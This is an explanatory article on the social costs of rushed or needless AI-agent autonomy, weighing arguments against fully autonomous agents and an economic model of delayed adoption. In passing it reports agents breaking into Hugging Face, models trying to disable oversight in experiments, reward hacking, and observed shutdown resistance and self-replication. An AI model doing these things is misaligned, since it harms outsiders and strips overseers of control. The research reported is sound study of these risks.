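# Social costs of hasty or unnecessary development of autonomous AI agents, and ways to restrain it

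## What AI agents are, and how haste or needless autonomy costs other people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Companies now use agents to write software and do parts of AI research, among other things. Critics say companies build agents faster than anyone can test them or adjust to them, and install them where simpler software would do. They say some of the resulting harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. Defenders of fast development answer that delay also hurts the people whom a useful system would have helped sooner. Proposals for slowing or redirecting the work range from design rules that a single engineering team can adopt to national laws.

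### An agent, a chatbot and a fixed program

A person who wants to move a dentist's appointment to next week, after work, could use a fixed program, a chatbot or an agent. A fixed program, such as the clinic's online booking form, follows steps that a programmer set in advance. It lists the free slots, enters the one the person picks in the clinic's diary, and sends a confirmation. A chatbot can explain how cancellations usually work and draft a polite email, but the person still has to send the email and settle the time. An agent takes the goal and works out the steps itself. It reads the person's calendar, logs in to the clinic's site, finds that the only slot after five o'clock is on Wednesday and clashes with a meeting, and emails four colleagues to move the meeting. The person gets the appointment, but four colleagues who never asked the software for anything have to rearrange their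 Wednesday.

Researchers define agents in slightly different ways. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, counts software as an agent if a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) controls it and it keeps a memory from one interaction to the next, plans several steps towards the user's goal, uses outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about small and medium-sized companies, requires less independence, since its agents work "within defined boundaries" and may stop to request approval. It also describes copilots, which assist a person with a task that the person is still doing. In *AI Agents & Global Governance*, Partnership on AI expects more independence, with agents setting goals of their own. The broad definition at the top covers all of these systems except copilots that only make suggestions,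 and a separate word describes how independent they are.

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person's approval. Some researchers grade it in levels, from a tool that waits for every instruction to a system that nobody oversees. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, distinguishes autonomy from goal complexity and action space. Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level objective into parts and adapt the plan over a long time. The action space is the set of things an agent can do in the world, which its tools determine. Autonomy, on this account, depends on how somebody has configured the system. The dentist agent could keep the same model, calendar and mailbox but be set to ask before it writes to anyone. Its autonomy is therefore largely a choice made by its developer or user.

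### What agents can do in late 2026, and who uses them

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and it cannot do every task that takes an expert two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

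The strongest agents now exceed the range this measure can reliably cover. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

AI companies use agents heavily on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters because agents are still unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and that they failed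 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including those two from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee. That is one employer's standard, but the result fits the general picture of systems that are very strong on some tasks and unreliable on others.

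Estimates of how widely companies use agents depend on who is surveyed and what is counted. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Zapier (2026), which sells automation software, asked a broader question, and 88% of the enterprise leaders it surveyed said that their organisations were using or testing agents. But only 30% of leaders at organisations with agents said that the agents handled most of their tasks without human intervention. The 30% figure is probably more informative, since a vendor has little reason to understate it, and it suggests that many of the systems companies call agents still run with a person close by.

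Surveys of AI use in general put an upper limit on how many businesses use agents, since agents are one kind of AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, while a representative survey by the US Census Bureau found that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in the spring. On the Census measure, then, no more than about a fifth of businesses can have been running agents in the spring. The share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*), but 55% of American workers do not use AI regularly for their work (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Time at Work*). Any of these workers may have to deal with an agent's email or mistake without having chosen to run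 an agent.

### "Too fast" and "unnecessary"

People who call development too fast mean that it outpaces testing, the law, or the ability of workers and institutions to adjust. The lag in testing is a small example. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, and in 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate.

Companies that buy agents have a similar lag. The consultancy Deloitte reports that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 21% have a mature model for governing them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, found that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, while most organisations were unsure how to evaluate and manage them. These figures somewhat overstate the gap because they compare future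 plans with current controls, which may catch up. Consultancies also sell advice on governance, which gives them an interest in reporting a gap. But if a company deploys an agent before working out its controls, the people the agent deals with in the meantime bear the risk.

An agent's autonomy is needless when a simpler or more supervised system would do the task about as well. Often the simpler system is a fixed workflow, a program whose order of steps a developer has set in advance. It may still use a language model for a particular step, such as drafting a reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes workflows as predictable, testable and cheaper, and points out that engineers can inspect the result of each step before the next one runs. It recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task requires open-ended choices.

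A booking form is enough for most dentist's appointments, but an agent may be worth having when the patient's week is full and something else has to move. *The Integrator Advantage* argues that many processes in smaller companies are like this, neither fully structured nor entirely creative. Judging whether autonomy is needless therefore takes some knowledge of the task, not just of whether the product is called an "agent".

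An agent can be released too hastily without being unnecessary, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent searches a power company's software for flaws and finds some that no workflow could. That agent is useful, but its makers may well release it before anyone has checked what it does to a live system. More time for testing would help. An agent that books routine appointments might be thoroughly tested and still be unnecessary, and waiting another year would not change that.

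### Social cost, with two sums

The social cost of an activity is its whole cost, including the part that falls on people who don't profit from it. An externality is the part of a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision. When the dentist agent disrupts four colleagues' Wednesday, their lost time is an externality. The calculations below use invented numbers, which can be read in any currency.

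In an example of haste, a developer can release an agent now or in three months. Releasing early earns the developer 10, but it exposes the developer to an expected harm of 1 and other people to a further expected harm of 12. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 is an expected harm of 1.

- Developer's gain from releasing early: 10 − 1 = 9
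- Society's gain from releasing early: 10 − 1 − 12 = −3

So the developer gains 9 by going early, and society as a whole loses 3. A developer that means no harm and judges the risk correctly can still make this choice, because it leaves out the loss of 12 that falls on other people. If a law made the developer pay for that loss, its own result would be −3 and it would wait.

The sum also counts as zero any benefits that early release may bring to outsiders. If other people gained 5 from having the agent three months sooner, society's result would change from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2. Much of the dispute over pace is about how large this benefit is. The harm is hard to estimate too. A developer can estimate its own gain of 10 from its sales forecasts, but the harm of 12 may fall on thousands of people who never learn what caused their loss.

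As an example of needless autonomy, suppose a firm can do a task with either an agent or a fixed workflow, and both cost the same to run. The agent's work is worth 100 to the firm, and the workflow's is worth 95. The workflow harms nobody, but the agent adds 8 of expected harm to others.

- Firm's gain from choosing the agent: 100 − 95 = 5
- Society's gain from choosing the agent: (100 − 8) − 95 = −3

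The agent here does more good than harm, and the firm can truthfully say that society is 92 better off than if the task were left undone. The agent is worse by 3 only when compared with the workflow, which would have delivered 95. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how good the workflow is. If it delivered only 90, the agent would be better by 2, with the same harm to other people.

Critics allege several kinds of costs. Agents create new security weaknesses, as the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) warns, and they can attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They produce code and messages that other people must spend time reviewing. They use energy, may take over jobs, and may erode trust if people can no longer tell whether a message comes from a person. People may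 also lose skills and control. In a poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of American users of language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, though the question was not about agents in particular. Some of these costs fall only partly on others. A user who forgets how to do something bears much of that loss personally, and some of a displaced worker's lost wages may reach customers as lower prices.

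### Restraint and leakage

Restraint here means any norm, code, commitment or law that slows, limits or redirects agent development. Under design norms, engineers should give a system no more autonomy than its task needs, so these norms mainly address needless autonomy. Professional codes of ethics give individual developers a duty to the public. AI companies can also set limits for themselves, such as pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. Governments can impose duties and penalties by law, and some campaigners want a moratorium, a halt for a set time or until a condition is met. Engineers can follow a design norm without permission from outside their team, but a moratorium also binds people who disagree with it and needs someone to enforce it.

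All of them face leakage, in which the restricted activity moves to a place, company or product that the restriction does not cover. A strict law may send developers to another country. A company that holds back may lose its customers to a rival, and a rule about "agents" may lead a vendor to sell much the same product under another name.

The calculation about early release can also show the effect of leakage. Suppose a restraint makes the developer wait, which spares society the loss of 3. If a rival that would otherwise have stayed out now releases an equivalent agent, society bears the same loss and the rival gets the earnings. If the rival is more careless, and its agent puts 15 of expected harm on other people instead of 12 with everything else equal, its release costs society 6. The restraint then does good on average only if the chance of the rival stepping in is below one half. If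 the rival is as careful as the first developer, the restraint cannot do net harm in this calculation. The case for restraint therefore depends on who is likely to step in as well as how likely anyone is to do so.

Partnership on AI notes that agents can amplify threats that cross national borders, such as election interference and disruption of critical infrastructure. So a country whose laws drive developers abroad could lose the earnings and still suffer some of the harm.

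## The argument that fully autonomous agents should not be built

The bluntest way to restrain AI agents is not to build the most autonomous ones. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as people hand over control, and that nobody should build an agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They do not object to less autonomous agents, and write in a companion post, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, that semi-autonomous agents may do more good than harm, depending on their tasks and how people control them.

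### Five levels of control

The paper adapts its scale from a blog post that introduced smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. Developers supply an agent with functions, ready-made pieces of code that do things such as send an email, and each higher level gives the language model more control over them. The last column here applies the scale to the dentist's appointment.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control | Moving the appointment |
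|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | The model drafts an email and the program displays it |
| Router | When functions run | How functions work | The model reads the request and picks the "move" path over the "cancel" path |
| Tool call | How functions run | Which functions run | The model fills in Wednesday at 5.30 and the program submits the booking |
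| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model checks the calendar, tries the clinic's site, emails colleagues and stops once it has a slot |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing | The site shows no late slots, so the model writes and runs a program that checks for cancellations every minute |

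A multi-step agent can email colleagues only if a developer has given it a function for email. Developers can therefore prevent a danger by leaving out a function or by blocking contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can go beyond the functions it was given and create security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

It is less clear which real agents belong in the bottom row. The table in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) puts any agent there that creates and runs new code, but the text adds "beyond predefined constraints". The addition matters a great deal in late 2026, when coding agents routinely write and run new code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That can't be right if running new code is enough, but it may be right if the agent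 must also be free of preset limits. A reader posted a critique generated by Google's Gemini chatbot on the 2025 paper's Hugging Face discussion page, which makes the fair point that all software runs within some constraints, and the paper doesn't specify which ones count.

Sellers have used the phrase "fully autonomous" more freely. Shortly after the paper appeared, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus and promoted it as fully autonomous. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, Mitchell called it an example of what she had been worried about.

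*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise affect its work. A coding agent that needs permission before every run would rank at or near the top of Mitchell's scale, but well below the top of this one. Mitchell's scale therefore partly measures the range of actions an agent can take, as well as how closely anyone supervises it.

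### Fourteen values

To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, product pages and news articles. They identified fourteen recurring values and considered how increasing autonomy would affect each.

| Value | Benefit | Risk | With more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An accurate agent becomes more useful | Models produce convincing errors, which build up over several steps | Risk rises |
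| Assistiveness | Users can do more, such as a blind person on a busy staircase | Job losses and over-reliance | Mixed |
| Consistency | No bad moods, hunger or lack of sleep | Similar cases get different treatment | Risk rises |
| Efficiency | Users finish more tasks, sooner | Finding and fixing the agent's errors takes time | Mixed |
| Equity | A meeting assistant can show who has had little time to speak | Models repeat biases in their training data | Mixed |
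| Flexibility | One agent can work with many systems | An agent connected to a bank account could drain it | Risk rises |
| Humanlikeness | Simulated people can replace human subjects in some research | Users become dependent or too trusting | Unclear |
| Privacy | Only the agent's provider need see a task | The agent holds personal data and may leak it | Risk rises |
| Relevance | Results suit the individual user | Results reinforce the user's prejudices | Mixed |
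| Safety | Robots can defuse bombs or remove poisons | Actions that look safe singly can combine to do harm | Risk rises |
| Security | Much the same as for privacy | Attackers can hijack an agent to reach other systems | Risk rises |
| Sustainability | Better forecasts of fires and floods | Carbon emissions and water use | Mixed |
| Trust | None | People rely on agents that don't deserve it | Risk rises |
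| Truthfulness | None | Agents spread falsehoods tailored to people's fears | Risk rises |

"Mixed" means that more autonomy brings both new benefits and new risks. The rating for humanlikeness is unclear because the text lists its risk as rising, while an appendix lists it as mixed.

They give safety the most weight because a failure can kill people or lead to breaches of privacy and security. A criminal who hijacks an agent could have it send out confidential files, which may ruin the user's reputation or finances and help the criminal choose further victims. Misplaced trust makes these risks worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

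Many of these harms fall on the user, who at least chose to run the agent, but others fall on outsiders, such as workers who lose their jobs and people whose details are in the user's contact list. The paper doesn't total the two kinds separately, so it gives no direct estimate of social cost.

### The argument in steps

Mitchell and colleagues write in ordinary prose, but their argument comes to this:

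1. Each level gives the system some control that people had at the level below.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to people, above all to their safety.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code without preset limits could override any control that people have left.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks, while semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance.
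5. People should not develop a technology whose foreseeable harms outweigh its benefits when a safer alternative exists.

Therefore, people should not develop fully autonomous agents.

Premise 5 is unstated in the paper, but the conclusion depends on something like it. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because the scale ranks systems by how much the model controls.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it does not hold in every case. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do little damage. An agent with full access to the web might be far more dangerous even if it often stops to ask for advice. The premise is more plausible when the task and tools stay the same and only the supervision changes. Even then, Feng and colleagues point out, a supervisor can make things worse if the material is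 too complex for them to follow.

The fourteen values don't establish the premise either. They are a careful list of what could go wrong, with no count of how often it does at each level of autonomy. In the appendix, the entries for a fully autonomous agent include unrestricted access to data and no way to verify that it is trustworthy. These entries describe an agent with no limits, so its ranking as the most dangerous is unsurprising.

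Whether an agent could override human control (premise 3) depends on where the control is. An agent may be able to rewrite a rule stored among its own files. A sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach, is harder to get round because it lies outside the agent's program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends sandboxes for this reason, for example to stop a system from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. But a sandbox can have flaws, and an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may find them, so the premise is sound as a warning.

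Premise 4 is the weakest. The paper's appendix lists "complete automation of complex processes" and possible breakthroughs on the climate as benefits of full autonomy. Perhaps the premise means that a semi-autonomous agent could deliver nearly all of this. Showing that would take a comparison like the earlier one between an agent and a workflow, which the paper doesn't make for any task. In response to the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could help to solve climate change and hunger, the paper says that people should keep some control over it too. That seems reasonable for climate research, where a scientist has time to approve each experiment, but less obviously so for defending a computer network against an attack that lasts a few seconds.

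"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a nuclear false alarm from 1980 to support human control. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The case is good evidence for requiring a human decision and a second source of information before an irreversible act. It is much weaker evidence about AI agents, because the computers that failed were issuing warnings, not pursuing a goal or writing their own code, and the people who caught the mistake relied on other machines. We also can't tell from one success how often people catch such errors, or how often they cause them.

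### A capability, a product or a use

The word "developed" in the paper's title suggests a ban on research, and the definition refers to what a system is "capable of". On that reading, the conclusion would forbid a capability and rule out most of today's coding agents. It would also be hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own work. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that its smolagents library uses a sandbox and comes with advice on keeping human oversight. An agent that writes code inside a sandbox has the capability but not the freedom that worries her.

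The paper's recommendations are milder than its title: clear levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods of verifying that it stays within its limits. In a later interview, IST's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, Mitchell said she wanted to change "the focus of attention" towards guardrails, security and privacy. So the conclusion makes most sense as a ban on a kind of product, an agent that people release or run with no enforceable limits on the code it writes. A company could comply by keeping the same model and changing the system around it.

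A ban on particular uses, by contrast, might allow an unsupervised agent to play a computer game but forbid the same agent to run a power station. Mitchell and colleagues don't propose this kind of ban, but an earlier paper they cite comes close to proposing one.

### The concern in 2023

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, urged researchers to anticipate the harms of agents before companies deployed them widely. They identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

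- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

With a search engine, a person writing a literature review has to type the queries, choose the papers and take the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the person no longer decides which papers are relevant. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which they treat as mostly a matter of how directly a system affects the world. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they affect little beyond the product they make.

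This paper covers costs to outsiders more fully than Mitchell's does. Some harms are delayed and spread across society, so that no single decision looks important. Its example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. It also describes "collective disempowerment", in which organisations hand over one function after another because agents are cheaper or more effective, and people gradually lose the ability to govern their communities or even to understand the decisions. Each organisation's share of the loss may be too small to make it stop. This externality could arise even if every user were satisfied with every agent.

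As a possible remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest barring systems above a threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military. This would restrict uses and leave most research alone, but it would first require a way to measure agency.

Chan and colleagues also answer two objections to their approach. Some critics say that calling software an agent relieves its makers of responsibility. They reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm, and that a developer can likewise be responsible for an agent. Other critics doubted that systems would become much more agentic soon. Chan and colleagues granted that the technical problems were real, but they expected larger models and more data to produce appreciably more agentic systems even without a breakthrough, and the agents of 2026 have confirmed that prediction.

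### Agents that choose their own goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) start from a different fear in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, that a system will replace the goal people gave it. They use a three-level scale from 1990. A level 1 system achieves set objectives, a level 2 system can adapt to a changing environment, and a level 3 system can develop its own objectives. They define fully autonomous AI as a level 3 system without responsible human oversight, and argue that it could pose an existential threat if its new goal were harmful to humanity.

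They give twelve arguments in all. Several concern systems that deceive people or get round controls, for example by reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Others concern bias, cyberattacks, job losses and blind trust. Their best evidence comes from experiments by Meinke and colleagues in 2024, in which leading models tried to disable oversight after the researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The nudging makes it hard to say how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also cite a count of media-reported AI incidents that stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 from February 2023. But that count covers every kind of AI, and both the use of AI and press interest in it grew greatly after ChatGPT appeared.

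Much of this applies well below level 3. A biased recruitment tool can harm applicants even if it only ranks them for a manager. Adewumi and colleagues say that level 2 weapons without responsible oversight would be enough to pose an existential threat. Their argument therefore depends more on the missing oversight than on the system's ability to choose goals. Yet they leave developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each case, and a developer that doesn't suffer all the harm from a failure has a reason to choose too little oversight.

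They also reject any time limit on their position. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the more modest claim that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings is premature. This is easier to defend, since it can be revised if better evidence appears.

### Who should have to prove what

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, asks whether people should build AGI at all, and argues that evolution has not shown general intelligence to be extremely valuable, as the usual case for AGI assumes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million. The animals that survived the extinction of the dinosaurs tended to be small and flexible in diet rather than clever. Humans have used their intelligence to invent nuclear weapons and other means of destroying themselves. On this view, even an AGI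 that shared human values could create new dangers, because the ability to change the world exceeds the ability to predict the results.

Klotz concludes from this uncertainty that, as a precaution, the people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than their opponents having to show that they are not. He says explicitly that this is not a prohibition.

The evolutionary part of the argument is shaky. Klotz compares one species with a group of horseshoe crab genera, which lasts longer than any of its members. He admits that the human record is short, that we see only the lineages that survived, and that AI may differ from biological intelligence in important ways. He also concedes that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, but replies that humans seem to create such dangers faster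 than they learn to control them.

But the rule that the developer must produce the evidence can be justified without the horseshoe crabs. A developer knows more about its agent than outsiders do, profits from releasing it, and can pass part of the harm to other people. The rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the developer then has to wait, whereas under the opposite rule it could go ahead.

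Klotz doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. A promise to be careful would be too little, but requiring proof would amount to a ban, because no finite series of tests can prove that an agent will never cause a disaster. The standard also has to account for the disadvantages of waiting.

### Objections and replies

Few rebuttals of Mitchell and colleagues have been published. Feng and colleagues come closest. They cite the paper's position and treat autonomy as a design choice that developers can adjust to the task. They accept that the risks of an agent that its user only observes may outweigh its benefits in most cases. But they think careful development may be justified in a closed environment, or where user intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

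The complaint that the evidence was thin came from a critique that a reader generated with the model DeepSeek R1 and posted on the paper's discussion page. Somebody replied that posting it proved the paper's point, because the reader had trusted a plausible but mistaken text. That reply did not address the complaint, which was largely correct in February 2025. A better reply is that waiting for full evidence means waiting until the harm has happened. The evidence has also improved since. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown among the behaviours researchers have observed in the most capable general models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can attack outsiders in practice. But this evidence does not measure how much the risk rises from one level of autonomy to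 the next, which premise 2 requires.

Another objection is that people make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between an agent alone and an agent with a human supervisor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 4 cases in 100 wrong. A supervisor catches 3 of the 4 errors but wrongly overrules the agent in 5 of the other 96 cases, so total errors rise from 4 to 6. If the supervisor wrongly overrules only 1 case, the total falls to 2. Supervision can help or hurt, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that human bias and error can amplify risks. Defenders of human control can answer that some errors are worse than others, and that it may be worth accepting five needless delays to stop one fatal dose of a drug.

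Agents can also give some people more independence. A blind person on a busy staircase can't stop to approve every instruction, and may prefer an agent to waiting for a human helper. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues more generally that agency in AI can give users capacities that passive systems do not. Mitchell and colleagues can reply that their ban would not cover a navigation aid, because it has no need to write and run unrestricted code. That reply works for their definition, but a broader rule requiring a person's approval for each action would hurt these users.

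The most damaging objection is that human supervision can become a formality. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of building software by describing it to an AI, finds that oversight becomes less reliable as agents gain autonomy. People trust the agent too much, tire of approving its requests and lose the skills they need to check its work. Some users never had those skills. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks "approve". If the user always clicks, the agent is about as risky as one that never asks.

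This weakens the claim that semi-autonomous agents are much safer, on which the case against full autonomy partly rests. One could take it as a reason to relax the ban, or to extend it to agents with only nominal supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes fewer and better-chosen approvals, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with more freedom for agents that have proved reliable. That would spare supervisors many needless approvals. But supervisors also learn from an agent's long run of good work to stop reading requests before approving them, so they may miss the rare bad one.

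## An economic model of how fast to adopt a risky technology, and the cost of delay

If developers have to show that an agent is safe before they release it, everyone else has to wait for any benefits it would bring. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled when such a wait is worthwhile. Their model covers any technology that can spread through an economy and might turn out to be dangerous. Their main example is generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They say little about agents, but the same reasoning applies to agents.

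### A year's wait

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates the main idea. If a technology is safe, it yields 10 a year for ten years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful. In that case, it yields 10 in its first year of use but does irreversible damage of 80, and its users then drop it. Society can adopt it now or in a year. Waiting loses a year's yield, because the ten years end on the same date either way.

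- Adopt now: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 80) = 66
- Wait, and learn during the year whether it is harmful: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72
- Wait, and learn nothing: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (10 − 80) = 58

A year's delay produces a gain of 6 if it settles whether the technology is harmful, and a loss of 8 if nothing is learned, as when nobody does any testing. Real delays usually fall somewhere in between. A year of testing must have more than a 57% chance of exposing a harmful technology for the delay to be worthwhile.

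Now suppose a firm makes the decision and would bear only a quarter of the damage, or 20. The firm values adopting now at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 20) = 78. This is more than the 72 it would get by waiting for the answer, so it adopts now, although society would do better to wait. The other 60 of damage is an externality, which falls on others. Society should wait for the answer whenever the chance of harm is above one in eight, but the firm would wait only if the chance were above one half. A charge of 12 for adopting early, which is the 20% chance of harm multiplied by the 60, would lower the firm's value of adopting now to 66, and it would then wait.

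### The assumptions

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy of many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one. Both improve every year, but the new one improves faster. At some point there may be a "disaster", meaning that the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. Sectors that use it then suffer damage every year, and some of them can't switch back. In one of their examples, language models become part of secondary education and may be impossible to remove even if they clearly harm learning.

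In the model, a better technology also does more damage in a disaster, since an AI that writes well can produce more convincing disinformation. People learn about the risk as time passes. In one example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%.

It is then best to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up once people are fairly sure that none is coming. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, caring only about the average result, and is cautious because some of the damage is permanent.

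### The main equation

A sector should switch when this year's gain from the new technology is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Each sector has a damage figure, δ, which is the damage it would suffer each year per unit of the new technology's quality. The sector should adopt if δ is below a threshold, L:

L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [ (α − s) / (μλη) − s / (ρ − gₒ) ]

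| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | A sector's output per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| s | The old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's (e^(−q) in the original) | 2/3 |
| μ | The current probability that a disaster is coming | 10% |
| λ | The yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | The probability that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
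| ρ | The discount rate, by which people value next year's output less than this year's | 4% |
| gₒ | The yearly growth of the old technology's quality | 2% |
| gₙ | The yearly growth of the new technology's quality | 2.6% or 3.8% |

The growth rates, λ, η and ρ come from Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration. The values of s and μ are invented, and describe a moment when the new technology is one and a half times as good as the old and some of the worry has passed.

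In the square brackets, α − s is this year's gain from switching. Dividing it by μλη, the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, gives 133. The last term, 33, is the value today of all the old technology's future output, which a trapped sector loses. The difference is 100. Multiplying by ρ − gₙ converts that lump sum into a tolerable yearly amount of damage for the sector.

L is 1 + 0.014 × 100 = 2.4 with the slower growth rate and 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 1.2 with the faster one. In the illustration, damage figures are spread evenly between 1 and 5, so 35% of sectors should use the new technology in the first case and only 5% in the second.

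### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

The technology is equally good in both cases at that moment, so the difference comes entirely from its future. Damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. The benefits grow too, but most of them then come so late that missing a few early years matters little. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

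Faster growth also makes adoption start earlier, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. If the two begin at equal quality and the chance of disaster is 20%, the equation has the first sectors adopting after about 9 years with fast growth and about 18 with slow growth. Adoption of the slower-growing technology overtakes that of the faster-growing one around year 22 and reaches every sector after about 40 years, compared with almost 60 for the faster-growing one. On these numbers, adoption of a fast-improving technology should start earlier and finish later.

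All of this assumes that the yearly damage after a disaster would be at least as large as everything the sector produces with the technology. Where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for more adoption instead. An agent that sorts invoices surely belongs in this second group, while an agent that controls a power grid might belong in the first. So the surprising result applies only to the dangerous uses of AI and is not a reason to slow down every use. The 40 and 60 years are also not forecasts, because they rest on assumptions such as the 20% starting risk, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

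For agents, the most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Testers can find some faults before release, but others appear only when an agent deals with real customers and other companies' software. If learning requires use, the result of making every sector wait is closer to the 58 in the first example than to the 72. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it may justify experiments in a few sectors. That would mean releasing agents early where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and monitoring them closely.

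The new technology in the model also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone buys it, so slow adoption never slows research. In reality, sales help pay for research. The model doesn't include competition between companies or countries either, which could make one country's caution less useful.

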